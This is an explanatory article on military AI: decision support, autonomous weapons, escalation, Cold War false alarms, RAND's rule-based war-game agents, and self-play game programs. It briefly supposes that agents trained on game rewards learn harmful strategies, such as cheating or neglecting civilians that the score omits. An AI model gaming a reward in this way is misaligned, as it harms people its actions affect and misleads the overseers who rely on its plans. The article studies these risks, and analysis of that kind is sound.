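# Military adoption of AI and the training of AI on strategy games: safety concerns, evidence and rules

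## What wargames, military AI and escalation are

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is the use of AI by armed forces. Besides weapons, it includes decision support, cyber operations, logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis, according to *FAQ artificial intelligence in military domain* by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. Armed forces used wargames to think about conflict long before AI. In a wargame, players fight a simulated war and face the results of their decisions. Researchers now put AI systems into wargames, sometimes to train the systems and sometimes to see what they do.

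Critics raise two worries about military AI and the training of AI on strategy games. The worry about training is that an AI system rewarded for winning war games learns harmful strategies. The worry about command is that AI in the systems officers use to plan and fight makes wars more likely to start or spread. People often treat these as one worry, but they rest on different evidence.

### Software that advises, weapons that attack

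A decision-support system is software that sorts information, predicts outcomes or proposes options for a person, who then decides. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, give the example of "Where's Daddy?". This Israeli system reportedly uses mobile-phone location data to alert its operators when a person the military has already picked as a target is at a given place. Someone then has to read the alert and order a strike.

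Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy drone, which could find and destroy enemy radar transmitters as early as the 1990s, arguably fits the Pentagon's definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. Its crew decides to launch it, but nobody chooses which radar it attacks. Whether a weapon flies or uses AI does not determine whether it is autonomous. A remotely piloted drone may leave every targeting decision to its pilot, as the news outlet A News points out, and some classifications count the landmine, which contains no AI, as an autonomous weapon.

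A human is "in the loop" when a weapon system cannot attack until that person approves, and "on the loop" when the system can attack by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The difference matters most when the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or lack of time, because the weapon will still fire if the human is only on the loop. The Pentagon's definition of autonomous weapons, which DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reproduces, includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. Horowitz (2025) explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that US policy does not require a human in the loop, contrary to a common belief.

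The same machine can fall on either side of the line. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the American Patriot missile system. In manual mode, the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, while in "auto-fire" mode the system engages by itself. The Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril, shows that policy matters too. Anduril has marketed it with an "operator on the loop", yet Just Security cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive said that the operator still makes the final call on each target. The degree of human control therefore depends as much on a weapon's settings and the orders for its use as on its technical abilities.

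The two kinds of system also cause harm in different ways. If an autonomous weapon misidentifies a civilian as a combatant, it attacks the civilian unless something intervenes. If a decision-support system makes the same error, harm follows only when a person believes the output and acts on it. This extra step is a safeguard when the person checks the output, but Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can turn the decision-maker into a passive approver. Autonomous weapons also act only during a mission, while decision-support software can shape the list of targets beforehand and the assessment of damage afterwards.

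Autonomous weapons have so far had fairly narrow uses. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) describes their use against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. According to the ICRC, these limits are loosening.

### Three uses of a wargame

The US military's planning doctrine defines wargames as representations of conflict or competition in an artificial environment, in which people make decisions and respond to the consequences. GAO's *Defense Analysis* (2023), a review by the US Congress's audit office, uses that definition. It distinguishes wargames from military exercises, which move real troops and equipment, and from computer simulations, which mostly produce numbers rather than centring on human decisions. Some wargames need only a few people around a table for an afternoon,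 while others take months to prepare.

The oldest uses of wargames are teaching and study. The maritime-security site CIMSEC describes a teaching game at the US Naval Academy in which first-year students act as a makeshift operations centre in South China Sea scenarios, so that they learn to make decisions under pressure. Games for study are designed to investigate a question. In May 2022, staff from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) watched a Navy game on moving supplies under attack, with more than 200 participants from over 40 organisations. The Navy planned to use the results in its logistics planning. Even games for study give tentative answers. A speaker on a podcast by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) repeats what he calls the field's big cliché, that wargaming is better at creating questions than answers.

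The newer use of wargames is to train or test a machine. *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* (Black and Darken, 2025) uses Atlatl, a deliberately simple combat game from the US Naval Postgraduate School. Units move over a map of hexagons, and the score depends on kills, losses and control of cities. A person can play against the computer through a web browser, or two programs can play each other unattended. A match between two programs is not strictly a wargame under the official definition, which requires people, but most writers call it one anyway, and this causes a good deal of confusion.

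### How a machine learns from a game

An agent is an AI system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal or score. Reinforcement learning is training in which the agent tries actions and the training procedure adjusts it towards those that earn more reward. The reward is simply a number that the designer attaches to events. At each step the agent receives a description of the situation, acts, collects its reward and faces a new situation. Training aims to make the total as large as possible, with later rewards usually counting for less:

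G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and γ (gamma) is a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 5 a hundred steps ahead adds about 1.8 to the total. An agent with a low γ gives little weight to distant rewards.

Corbett (2026), in *AGAMOTTO*, gives an example of such numbers. AGAMOTTO is a US Army prototype that trains agents in a combat simulation so that it can suggest plans to junior leaders within about six hours. Two squads of roughly ten soldiers meet in a digital copy of a training village in California. The agent earns 5 points when the enemy unit dies and loses 5 when its own squad does. It also earns 0.45 for each enemy death and loses 0.50 for each friendly death, with tiny amounts for moving nearer to the enemy, moving away or bumping into obstacles. The list does not include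 civilians. Leaving aside γ and the tiny amounts, an attack that kills all ten enemies and loses nine friendly soldiers scores 5 points, while an agent that never makes contact scores about zero. Winning with fewer friendly deaths scores higher, so the agent has a reason to protect its own side. But its only basis for weighing lives against success is the set of numbers the designer chose.

An agent also needs an opponent to train against. In self-play, it improves by playing copies or earlier versions of itself, which are about as strong as it is. Learning agents have reached expert or superhuman level in board and video games such as Go and StarCraft. Combat simulations have proved harder. When Black and Darken wrote, learned agents had not yet surpassed humans or programs with hand-written rules in these simulations, and their performance often fell as the scenarios grew.

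Language models are AI systems that learn differently, by training on large amounts of text to produce text. Developers often train them further to follow instructions, in many cases by rewarding answers that people rate highly. A language model can take part in a wargame without any practice at wargames. A researcher describes a crisis in words, lists the options and asks for a decision, as in recent experiments on simulated nuclear crises. Such an experiment tests the model, and its results are not evidence that playing the game taught the model anything.

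### Why a machine's success tells little about people

In Atlatl, on a map with a single city, holding the city earns 24 points per phase and destroying a full-strength enemy unit earns 100. An agent that wins repeatedly will therefore come to treat about four phases in the city as worth one enemy unit. This trade comes from the scoring rule, and the agent's wins don't show whether a real commander would make it.

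Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that games between language models give data about models, and that reading them as studies of human conflict is a category error. In their view, a wargame for study draws out the judgement of human players, who bring professional habits, knowledge of their institutions and a tolerance for risk shaped by career and culture. Much of the value lies in why the players acted as they did, which is why the discussion after the game matters. A search for the best-scoring strategy includes neither the players' judgement nor their reasons.

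Language models learn from human writing, so their choices probably carry some trace of human thinking. But the published record is a lopsided sample of strategic thought, and Panda and Reddie add that it is hard to work out why a given model made a given move. Nobody can yet separate the trace of human thinking from whatever else shapes a model's choices.

Games played by AI models can still be useful. An army that plans to let a model advise its commanders should want to know how the model behaves in a crisis, and a game is a reasonable place to start. But it would be a mistake to conclude that a president would threaten a nuclear strike because a model did.

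### Escalation, by design or otherwise

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intended it. *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, adds that the increase must cross a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. By this definition, more shelling of the same kind may not count as escalation, but a single shell on a capital almost certainly does.

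A small invented crisis shows how escalation can happen. Two neighbouring countries, A and B, dispute a river valley, and their patrols have exchanged rifle fire.

- A's government is losing ground and orders its artillery to shell B's barracks, knowing that B will see this as a step up. This is deliberate escalation.
- A's air force jams a border radar to protect a reconnaissance flight, which its officers regard as routine. B relies on that radar for warning of an attack on its capital, takes the jamming for the start of one and puts its missiles on alert. This is inadvertent escalation: A meant to jam the radar, and did not expect B to see a step up.
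- One of A's gun crews enters the wrong coordinates and hits a village in B. This is accidental escalation, because nobody meant to attack the village at all.

Each kind of escalation has happened in past wars. Germany deliberately began unrestricted submarine warfare in the First World War to break a stalemate. In 1950 United Nations forces pushed into North Korea without expecting China to intervene. China did intervene, which led to two more years of war. On 24 August 1940 German bombers hit London by mistake, and the Royal Air Force deliberately retaliated by raiding Berlin the following night. That raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz.

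Strategists often picture escalation as a ladder, with peace at the bottom, all-out nuclear war at the top and each rung more intense than the last. In the border crisis, the rungs might run from patrols to rifle fire, artillery and air strikes on cities. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew up a 44-rung ladder in 1965, and more than half the rungs involved some use of nuclear weapons. The ladder is a useful picture, but *Dangerous Thresholds* identifies two faults in it: opponents may disagree about which of two acts is the higher rung, and states sometimes escalate without meaning to, whereas nobody can fall up a ladder. The study instead compares escalation to people picking their way along a steep ravine, where a slip takes them down towards the worst outcome.

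The three kinds of escalation call for different remedies. Threats can deter an enemy who is considering a deliberate step, but they do not help when a government does not know it is escalating. That government needs to learn where the other side's thresholds lie. Preventing accidents requires reliable equipment, clear orders and training. These remedies can conflict, since preparations that make a threat credible may also make accidents more likely.

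*Wars Are Not Accidents*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, finds that few conflicts in history broke out without policymakers' authorisation. This is a reason for less alarm about accidental war, but the finding concerns how wars begin. The Korean case concerns how a war already under way grew, and the record of misjudgement there is harder to dismiss.

### Two worries, two kinds of evidence

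The concern about training AI on strategy games is that an agent will learn a harmful strategy from a game's rewards and then use it outside the game. Supporting that concern requires evidence of both steps. An agent in a laboratory might learn to sacrifice its own troops or break every truce and still endanger no one, as long as it controls nothing outside the game and uses the strategy only there.

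The worry about using AI in military command is that it could make a crisis more dangerous, depending on how quickly systems act, what they get wrong, how much officers trust them and how an opponent interprets the result. *Dangerous Thresholds* argues that people, rather than weapons, escalate, but that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality also lets it cross thresholds faster. This could apply to software that was never trained on games. A warning system with hand-written rules can raise a false alarm, and a perfectly accurate targeting tool can rush a government past the point where it would have stopped to talk.

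Evidence for one worry is therefore not evidence for the other. If an agent learns to cheat at a game, that does not show that a decision-support system will widen a war. Nor does a false alarm in a command centre show how reinforcement learning affects an agent's strategies. A tool like AGAMOTTO could in principle raise both worries, because it trains on a combat score and then advises a leader. Researchers would still need to test the agent to learn whether its plans neglect what the score leaves out, and test lieutenants to learn whether they would notice this when hurried. Corbett had planned the tests of lieutenants but not yet run them.

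## How automation could start or widen a war, from Cold War false alarms to today

Automated systems wrongly reported nuclear attacks several times during the Cold War. Declassified records of the American cases describe the checks that stopped each alarm and how many minutes they took. Most arguments about AI and escalation are about whether those checks would still work if machines did more and people had less time.

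### The attack of 9 November 1979

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is a joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass Soviet attack. A test scenario had entered the live warning display, and the system automatically sent the warning to other command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the episode to President Jimmy Carter in a secret memo, which Odom of the White House staff forwarded (*NORAD False Alarm*, 1979).

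Officers first compared the display with the sensors. Satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines were working normally and had picked up nothing to match the display. Radars were also working and had detected no missiles from submarines, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which ran the nuclear bombers, received some sensor data directly and noticed the mismatch within a minute. The command centres then held a conference call and judged the attack false less than six minutes after the first alarm.

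NORAD still launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown wrote that the alert level of the nuclear forces never rose, while Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's memo is much closer to the event, but he had an interest in reassuring the president.

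NORAD had been testing software on computers connected to the warning system, and nobody ever established how the test scenario got into that system. Newspapers nevertheless blamed someone for loading the wrong tape. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing and had been refused the money. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) records that it got a separate test site after the alarm.

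Brown was reassured because people had overridden a computer's mistake. The political scientist Scott Sagan was less reassured. According to the National Security Archive's summary of his argument, the same alarm could have gone worse during a political crisis or if it had coincided with Soviet missile tests. The record is also biased towards false alarms that people caught, because one that nobody caught might have left no one to document it. It shows that the checks can work, but provides little evidence of how often they would.

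### Petrov's alarm, 1983

The Soviet Union's best-known false alarm came at a worse moment. From 1981 the main task of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was to detect any preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents from the National Security Archive (2018) show that in 1983 some senior Soviet officials feared the West would attack under cover of a NATO exercise. That September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard.

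On 26 September Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on overnight duty in the Serpukhov-15 bunker when satellites reported an American missile launch, and then four more. He later told interviewers he had reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles (Sweeney 2022, *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound*). Physics Today notes that he also distrusted the satellite system. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual.

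Petrov didn't wait for radar to confirm or rule out the attack. He judged the alarm false in under five minutes, largely on a guess, according to Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment*. He told his superiors so in a firm voice, but by his own account in the Sun Journal he was "not even close to 100 percent" sure. He could relax only once the missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes after the alarm in Sweeney's version. The satellite had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as a launch, and a program meant to filter out such errors had failed, the broadcaster RFE/RL reports.

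Petrov's role is easy to overstate, because an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so he was not the only person between the satellite and a Soviet launch, and the story rests mainly on interviews he gave years later. Still, he made a different kind of check from the American officers in 1979, who compared a display with other sensors. He compared the alarm with what he thought an American government would do. A programmer could have written his rule into the software, but only by thinking of it beforehand, and the rule would fail against an enemy who did begin with a few missiles.

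### What a single alarm is worth

Petrov's doubt was reasonable for another reason, which has to do with arithmetic. Suppose that on any given occasion the chance of a real attack is 1 in 10,000. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of the occasions when there is no attack. When it sounds, the chance that an attack is under way is

(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

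or about 1%. Counting cases makes this less strange. In a million occasions there are 100 attacks, of which the system detects 99. There are also 999,900 occasions without an attack, and 1% of those produce 9,999 false alarms. Real attacks therefore account for 99 alarms out of 10,098.

These numbers are invented, but real warning systems do produce far more alarms than attacks. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, counted 147 conferences that American command centres held between January 1979 and June 1980 to evaluate a possible threat to North America, or about two a week. Four led to a higher-level threat assessment conference. The causes were a falling rocket body, the test scenario, a Soviet training launch and a faulty computer chip. The top-level conference, which brings in the president, had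 never met.

The American system's main protection was to combine satellites, which detect heat, with radar, which tracks objects in flight. Sunlight on a cloud may cause a false alarm from a satellite but should not cause one from radar. Suppose a second sensor has the same error rates as the one in the example, and its errors are independent of the first sensor's.

| What the sensors report | Chance of a real attack |
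|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.01% |
| First sensor sounds | about 1% |
| First sounds, second stays silent | 0.01% |
| Both sound | about 50% |
| A third independent sensor sounds as well | about 99% |

If the second sensor stays silent, the chance of a real attack falls back to what it was before the first alarm. Over the million occasions, waiting for the second sensor removes about 9,900 of the 9,999 false alarms and misses about one more real attack. This is a very good trade-off, but only for a government that has time to wait.

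### When there is no time to check

Hart and Goldwater put the flight time of a Soviet land-based missile at about 30 minutes. A submarine-launched missile could arrive much sooner and destroy the sensors and command posts needed to assess the rest of the attack.

On 3 October 1979 a single radar on the American west coast reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) described listening to the call and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. No second radar confirmed the track, and the duty officer decided not to bring in the president's senior advisers. The object was a falling rocket body. Odom noted that the White House could have put Carter on the line at once, but only with uncertain data. Reaching him faster would not have resolved that uncertainty without data from a second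 radar.

If a government must decide before the second sensor can report, the chance that the attack is real is still only 1%, as the table shows. If it launched at that point, it would be responding to a false alarm 99 times in 100. Faster missiles could force a government to decide that early, and so can its own war plans. The nuclear analyst Bruce Blair argued that safeguards, such as confirming an attack, weakened in the late 1970s, once American war plans came to include launching while an attack was still on its way.

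A tense crisis also changes how likely an attack seems after an alarm. If officers already believe the chance of attack is 1%, the same single alarm raises their estimate to 50%. They may be right to start from a higher figure, but if fear has inflated it, the alarm makes their error larger. Soviet officers in 1983 had been told for two years to expect a strike.

AI could improve or worsen these odds. Software that cut false alarms from 1% to 0.1% without missing more attacks would raise the chance that an alarm signals a real attack from about 1% to about 9%. Faster analysis could also leave more time for checking. These benefits are the best argument for AI in warning systems, and a serious one, but they depend on commanders using the extra time to check and on the software's errors being independent of the other sensors' errors. A program that combines satellite and radar data into one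 confident verdict could hide the kind of disagreement that exposed the 1979 alarm as false.

### Exchanges faster than people can follow

On 3 June 1980 a faulty chip in a NORAD communications computer replaced zeros in a routine message with 2s, so the message reported nonexistent missiles. The duty officer had instructions to alert Strategic Air Command's bomber crews at any indication of attack, and the crews ran to their planes and started the engines. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because the procedure was still running. When journalists asked whether Soviet officers might detect such an American alert and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction, an unnamed US defence official replied, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do."

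A "flash war" is a chain reaction of automated military responses at machine speed. Suppose two navies use defences that respond to threats automatically. One side's drone turns towards a ship, the ship automatically jams it, and the other drones treat the jamming as an attack and fire. Each system has followed its owner's rules, but neither government has decided to fight. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists this among several dangers that analysts expect from military AI, along with planners relying on recommendations they cannot inspect.

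*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), an exploratory RAND study by Wong and colleagues, used a wargame with human players whose forces included AI and autonomous systems. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they used those settings to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game.

The two results are in tension, because a player who gives machines more control to look committed also loses some of the time needed to stop. In an ordinary crisis, a government can send ships as a warning and then call them back, but it is harder to take back a response that has already happened. One game cannot show how often this would happen, and the study calls for more games with other scenarios. But because people made the decisions, the game is better evidence of how officers behave than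 a match between two programs.

Fast automated defences can also prevent escalation. If a ship's defences shoot down a missile that a person would have been too slow to stop, nobody dies and the captain has less reason to hit back. The argument that automation makes escalation more likely is therefore weakest for systems that only intercept missiles and strongest for those that can attack whatever launched them.

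### Signals that machines misread

A government under threat often acts ambiguously on purpose. It may move a warship closer but hold its fire, or pull back one unit while leaving another in place. The other side has to work out whether the move is a threat, a precaution or an offer to stop. RAND's study concludes that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signals of de-escalation. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology warns in *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* that forces may rush to adopt systems that cannot grasp context, before the people using them understand how they fail.

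RAND's players exposed a problem that better software would not fix. An opponent can see a ship but cannot easily tell whether it is set to fire by itself. An opponent who doesn't know about that setting won't be deterred by it, and may discover it only when the ship fires.

People misread signals as well. In November 1983 NATO's exercise Able Archer rehearsed command procedures for a war, and Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* (2026) recounts that a later US intelligence review concluded some Soviet leaders may have feared the exercise hid a real attack, though it was uncertain how strong that fear was. No AI was involved. A machine's misreadings should be compared with those of frightened officials, but nobody has measured both in a real crisis. AI might even help by pointing out an innocent explanation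 that an official had overlooked.

### Finding the weapons meant to survive

Nuclear deterrence relies on each side being able to retaliate after a first strike. Submarines and mobile launchers make this possible because the enemy does not know where they are. A government that expects them to survive can risk treating a doubtful alarm as false, but one that fears losing them has a reason to use them early.

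AI could weaken that trust by combining data from many sensors to track hidden launchers. Experts convened by RAND raised this possibility, according to Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018). Even if the tracking doesn't work, a government that believes its forces have become vulnerable may build more of them, disperse them or put them on higher alert. The experts also worried that commanders might order strikes on the advice of AI assistants that had received false information. They point out in their RAND paper that an AI system can affect escalation in this way without being connected to the launchers.

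AI surveillance can reassure the side that is watching, as its defenders argue. An ambiguous report is less frightening if sensors show that the enemy's missiles are still in their garages. But the same sensors also show the watching side where to aim, which endangers the side being watched. More information makes both sides safer only if it reveals preparations for an attack without revealing the location of every weapon that could be used to retaliate, and tracking software cannot easily do one without the other.

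### Retaliation arranged in advance

A government that fears losing its leaders in a first strike can arrange for retaliation without them. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a system for this called Perimeter. Under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions and lost contact with political and military leaders, a few officers in an underground bunker could launch command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to missiles in their silos. The National Security Archive calls the system semi-automatic. Bruce Blair was uneasy that it left launch orders to so few people and so much automation.

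Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that the RAND paper describes, would take delegation further. A submarine would release it in the Arctic, and it would cross the ocean and avoid antisubmarine defences by itself before reaching the American coast. It needs some autonomy because radio contact is difficult underwater. Its presumed purpose is revenge after an American first strike.

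Delegating retaliation is dangerous because the conditions for it could appear to be met when no attack has taken place. But delegation can also be stabilising, which critics tend to overlook. If Soviet leaders were sure that retaliation would follow even after their deaths, they had less need to launch on a warning that might be false. Perimeter may have given them time to wait for radar confirmation. Whether this benefit outweighs the danger depends on how rarely the conditions could be met by accident, and on whether the last officers in the chain would feel free to refuse to launch.

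### Force without a crew

A government may hesitate to send a pilot over a hostile coast because the pilot could die or be captured. A drone removes that risk, which makes the mission easier to approve. More missions lead to more collisions, interceptions and shootings, any of which might start a larger conflict. The United States and China both plan large fleets of uncrewed craft in the Pacific. Breaking Defense reports that after a tabletop wargame on such encounters, the Center for a New American Security urged Washington to lead in setting rules for avoiding collisions.

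The loss of a drone, on the other hand, kills nobody, so a government can protest, claim compensation or do nothing without seeming to abandon its own dead. Uncrewed craft might therefore cause more incidents while making each one less dangerous. The total risk depends on both the number of incidents and the danger of each, and nobody has reliable figures for either. Suppose a country has ten clashes a year involving crews, each with a 2% chance of leading to wider fighting. That gives an expected 0.2 wider fights a year. Thirty clashes between drones at 1% each would raise the expected number to 0.3, while fifteen would lower it to 0.15.

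RAND's wargame suggested that crewed systems may deter attacks better than uncrewed ones, plausibly because an attacker knows that a government would find it hard to ignore the killing of its sailors. But it also suggested that allies may not see a switch to uncrewed systems as a weaker promise to defend them.

The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* (2026) concludes that escalation thresholds depend on targets, physical damage and casualties, and that using AI does not by itself raise or lower the nuclear threshold. The study, carried out with the office of NATO's chief scientist, included a workshop in Washington on an imagined mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. Participants ranked possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They most favoured diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by strikes with conventional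 weapons, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They regarded setting off a nuclear explosion to disable the drones' electronics as highly escalatory and politically unacceptable.

The workshop's experts said what they thought they would prefer, without the fear or casualties of a real conflict, and they considered NATO's choices rather than Moscow's. Their conclusion is still plausible, because a government whose barracks have been destroyed will care more about the damage than about the software that guided the attack. This narrows the worry about AI considerably. But the Atlantic Council also finds that AI's speed and opacity leave more room for error and misjudgement, and that complex systems can make it hard to tell an enemy's interference from a malfunction. AI can therefore make it easier to cross a threshold by mistake, even if the thresholds themselves don't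 change.

### Simulated reports that lose their label

The oldest of these accidents could now happen in a new way. Armed forces use AI tools to write exercise scenarios and to help staffs plan during exercises, and these tools summarise and forward text very quickly. The Eurasia Review commentary describes a hypothetical failure in which an exercise includes an invented missile strike. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing as background and recommends an urgent response. At some point the words "exercise only" disappear. An officer then receives three reports that agree because they all derive from the same invented strike.

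No exercise is known to have gone wrong in this way. According to the commentary, no breach caused by AI was reported in either a US Army planning experiment with British and Polish partners or NATO's STEADFAST DUEL 2026, which had about 8,000 participants.

The mechanism is plausible because it defeats the check that worked in 1979. An officer who mistakes the three reports for independent sensors will read the bottom row of the table and conclude that an attack is 99% likely. If all three repeat a single source, the second and third add no evidence, and the correct figure is still about 1%. In 1979 the false attack also appeared on screens in several command centres at once, but officers could tell it was false by checking the raw data from satellites and radars. A staff officer reading a fluent briefing may not have such data, and automation bias would make him less likely to ask for it.

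The commentary's remedies are mostly mundane and practical. It proposes that the record of where a report came from stay attached through every summary and export, and that training tools have permissions that expire and cannot authorise a real operation. It also recommends that exercise directors test these protections by deliberately removing a label, replaying an old briefing, or sending a simulated order towards a live system, then measure what gets through and how long recovery takes. These controls need not change the scenario, which can be as frightening as its designers like, provided that exercise reports cannot enter the live system unmarked. Some officers will still object that the controls make exercises slow and artificial.

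## Computer players in war games, from written rules to self-play

In the early 1980s the RAND Corporation built a wargame in which programs could play the American and Soviet leaders. Analysts wrote the programs' rules, including those for using nuclear weapons. The famous game-playing programs of the 2010s found most of their strategies through self-play. Armed forces have tried both approaches. Researchers have recently asked a language model to play the enemy, which is in some ways a return to RAND's method.

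### RAND's Ivans and Sams

The project answered a 1978 complaint from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, about the way analysts studied nuclear strategy (Shukiar, 1985, *Automated War Gaming*). Games between human teams captured politics and surprise, but nobody could repeat them reliably, because each team responded differently and a team that replayed a scenario already knew how it had gone. Analysts could repeat a computer simulation as often as they liked, but it left out how leaders behave.

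RAND replaced the human teams with programs that followed rules of behaviour, as Davis and Winnefeld (1983) outline in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center*. A Red Agent played the Soviet Union and a Blue Agent played the United States, while other programs handled third countries and worked out the results of battles. People could still take over any decision. Bennett and Davis (1984) report in *The Role of Automated War Gaming in Strategic Analysis* that learning to use people and machines together was very challenging.

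Each agent was a chain of command. A program at the top represented the national leadership and chose a war plan, and programs below it carried out the plan in each region. Most of the programs were inactive most of the time. If the enemy used nuclear weapons while a regional commander was fighting a conventional war, this broke one of the plan's limits. The simulated clock stopped, the commander's program passed the problem up, and the top program reassessed the whole war.

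Davis, Bankes and Kahan (1986) give examples of these rules in *A New Methodology for Modeling National Command Level Decisionmaking in War Games*. One reads "If NATO-is-mobilizing Then Let Strategic-warning be Eur-gen-conv", which means that a simulated Soviet leadership treats a NATO mobilisation as warning of a conventional war in Europe. The model used many such rules to form a few broad judgements about how the war was going, its prospects and its risks, then used a table to turn those judgements into a decision on escalation.

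One sample table covers a war in Europe after a demonstrative use of nuclear weapons. If Soviet forces have met their goals, the program ends the war. If they are making progress, with good prospects and low risk, it first tests plans that do not escalate further, and considers general use of tactical nuclear weapons in Europe only if those plans fail.

To test a plan, the system copied the state of the war, simulated the plan and then restored the original state. This "look-ahead" could show that the plan needed troops who were already fighting elsewhere, or that the enemy would probably strike first during the preparations. The simulation used the program's own model of the enemy, which could be wrong. One Soviet program had six possible models of the American leadership, ranging from a hesitant government that might surrender rather than risk a large war to one willing to strike first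 with nuclear weapons.

Shukiar described a way for the programs to change their picture of the enemy during a game, though RAND had not yet built it. A year later, Davis and colleagues had written illustrative rules for these changes. The Soviet program switched to a picture of a hesitant enemy after more than ten days of conventional war in Europe without any warning of escalation. It switched to the most aggressive picture after a warning of escalation beyond nuclear use in Europe. A false warning could therefore leave the program planning against a more aggressive enemy than the one it faced, much as Soviet officials may have done during Able Archer.

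RAND analysts did not know how Soviet leaders would behave in a nuclear war, so they planned several versions of the Soviet leadership, called "Ivans", and several of the American leadership, called "Sams". To create one, an analyst wrote a short essay on the leadership's world view, values and temperament, filled in a checklist on matters such as willingness to use nuclear weapons, and sketched how the leadership would think through a few key situations. The analyst then wrote detailed rules.

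Davis and colleagues admitted that no expert could supply proven rules, because there had been very few superpower crises and no superpower wars. They proposed to judge the programs by softer standards, such as whether the programs usually performed as well as experienced human control teams and considered what former policymakers thought important. They also expected analysts to override "occasional model stupidities", and wrote that programs acting alone would have to meet stricter standards.

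The Ivans are therefore evidence of what American analysts believed about Soviet escalation, not of how Soviet leaders would have acted. But an analyst who thought a written rule reckless could find it, read it and change it, an advantage that later programs mostly lost. Davis (1989) argues in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents* that the rigour of modelling can change basic ideas about escalation, citing an assessment of NATO's strategy of flexible response as an example. He led the project, so his view that such agents had revolutionary potential is not neutral.

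RAND also considered calculating decisions instead of writing rules for them. In *Treatment of Escalation in the RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, Glaser and Davis (1983) compared written rules with formal decision analysis, which weighs each option by its possible results and their likelihood. They concluded that such analysis might be invaluable for developing and checking the rules, even if little of it remained in the finished programs.

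### What self-play changed

With self-play, designers supply a game's rules and a score but no longer have to write the strategy. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. It had first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing itself. AlphaGo Zero, presented in 2017, used no human games and won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee. This showed that a program could surpass human knowledge of Go through self-play alone.

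Go is a convenient game for a machine because both players see the whole board. The video game StarCraft II is closer to war, since each player builds an army and cannot see most of what the enemy is doing. The game also exposes a weakness of simple self-play, in which a program can cycle through the same strategies without becoming any harder to defeat. It may learn to beat an early attack with a strong defence, then to beat that defence by expanding its economy, then to beat the expansion with an early attack.

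DeepMind trained AlphaStar, its StarCraft II program, in a league designed to stop it from forgetting how to beat old strategies. The main agents practised against one another and against stored earlier versions, so an agent that forgot how to beat an old strategy would lose to it. The league also contained "exploiters", agents trained only to find weaknesses in the others, and the main agents kept losing to them until they improved. AlphaStar, which had started by imitating human games, ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server in 2019. The league suggests that the variety of opponents matters as well as the amount of practice.

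OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five fight over a map. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none, which showed that self-play could produce teamwork and plans that take most of an hour to produce results. The match used only 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which won over 99% of more than 7,000 games, though a few teams found ways to beat it. OpenAI estimated that the program had practised for about 45,000 years of play. No army could give a program that much practice in real war, so any military use of self-play depends on a simulator.

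### Regret matching with two ports

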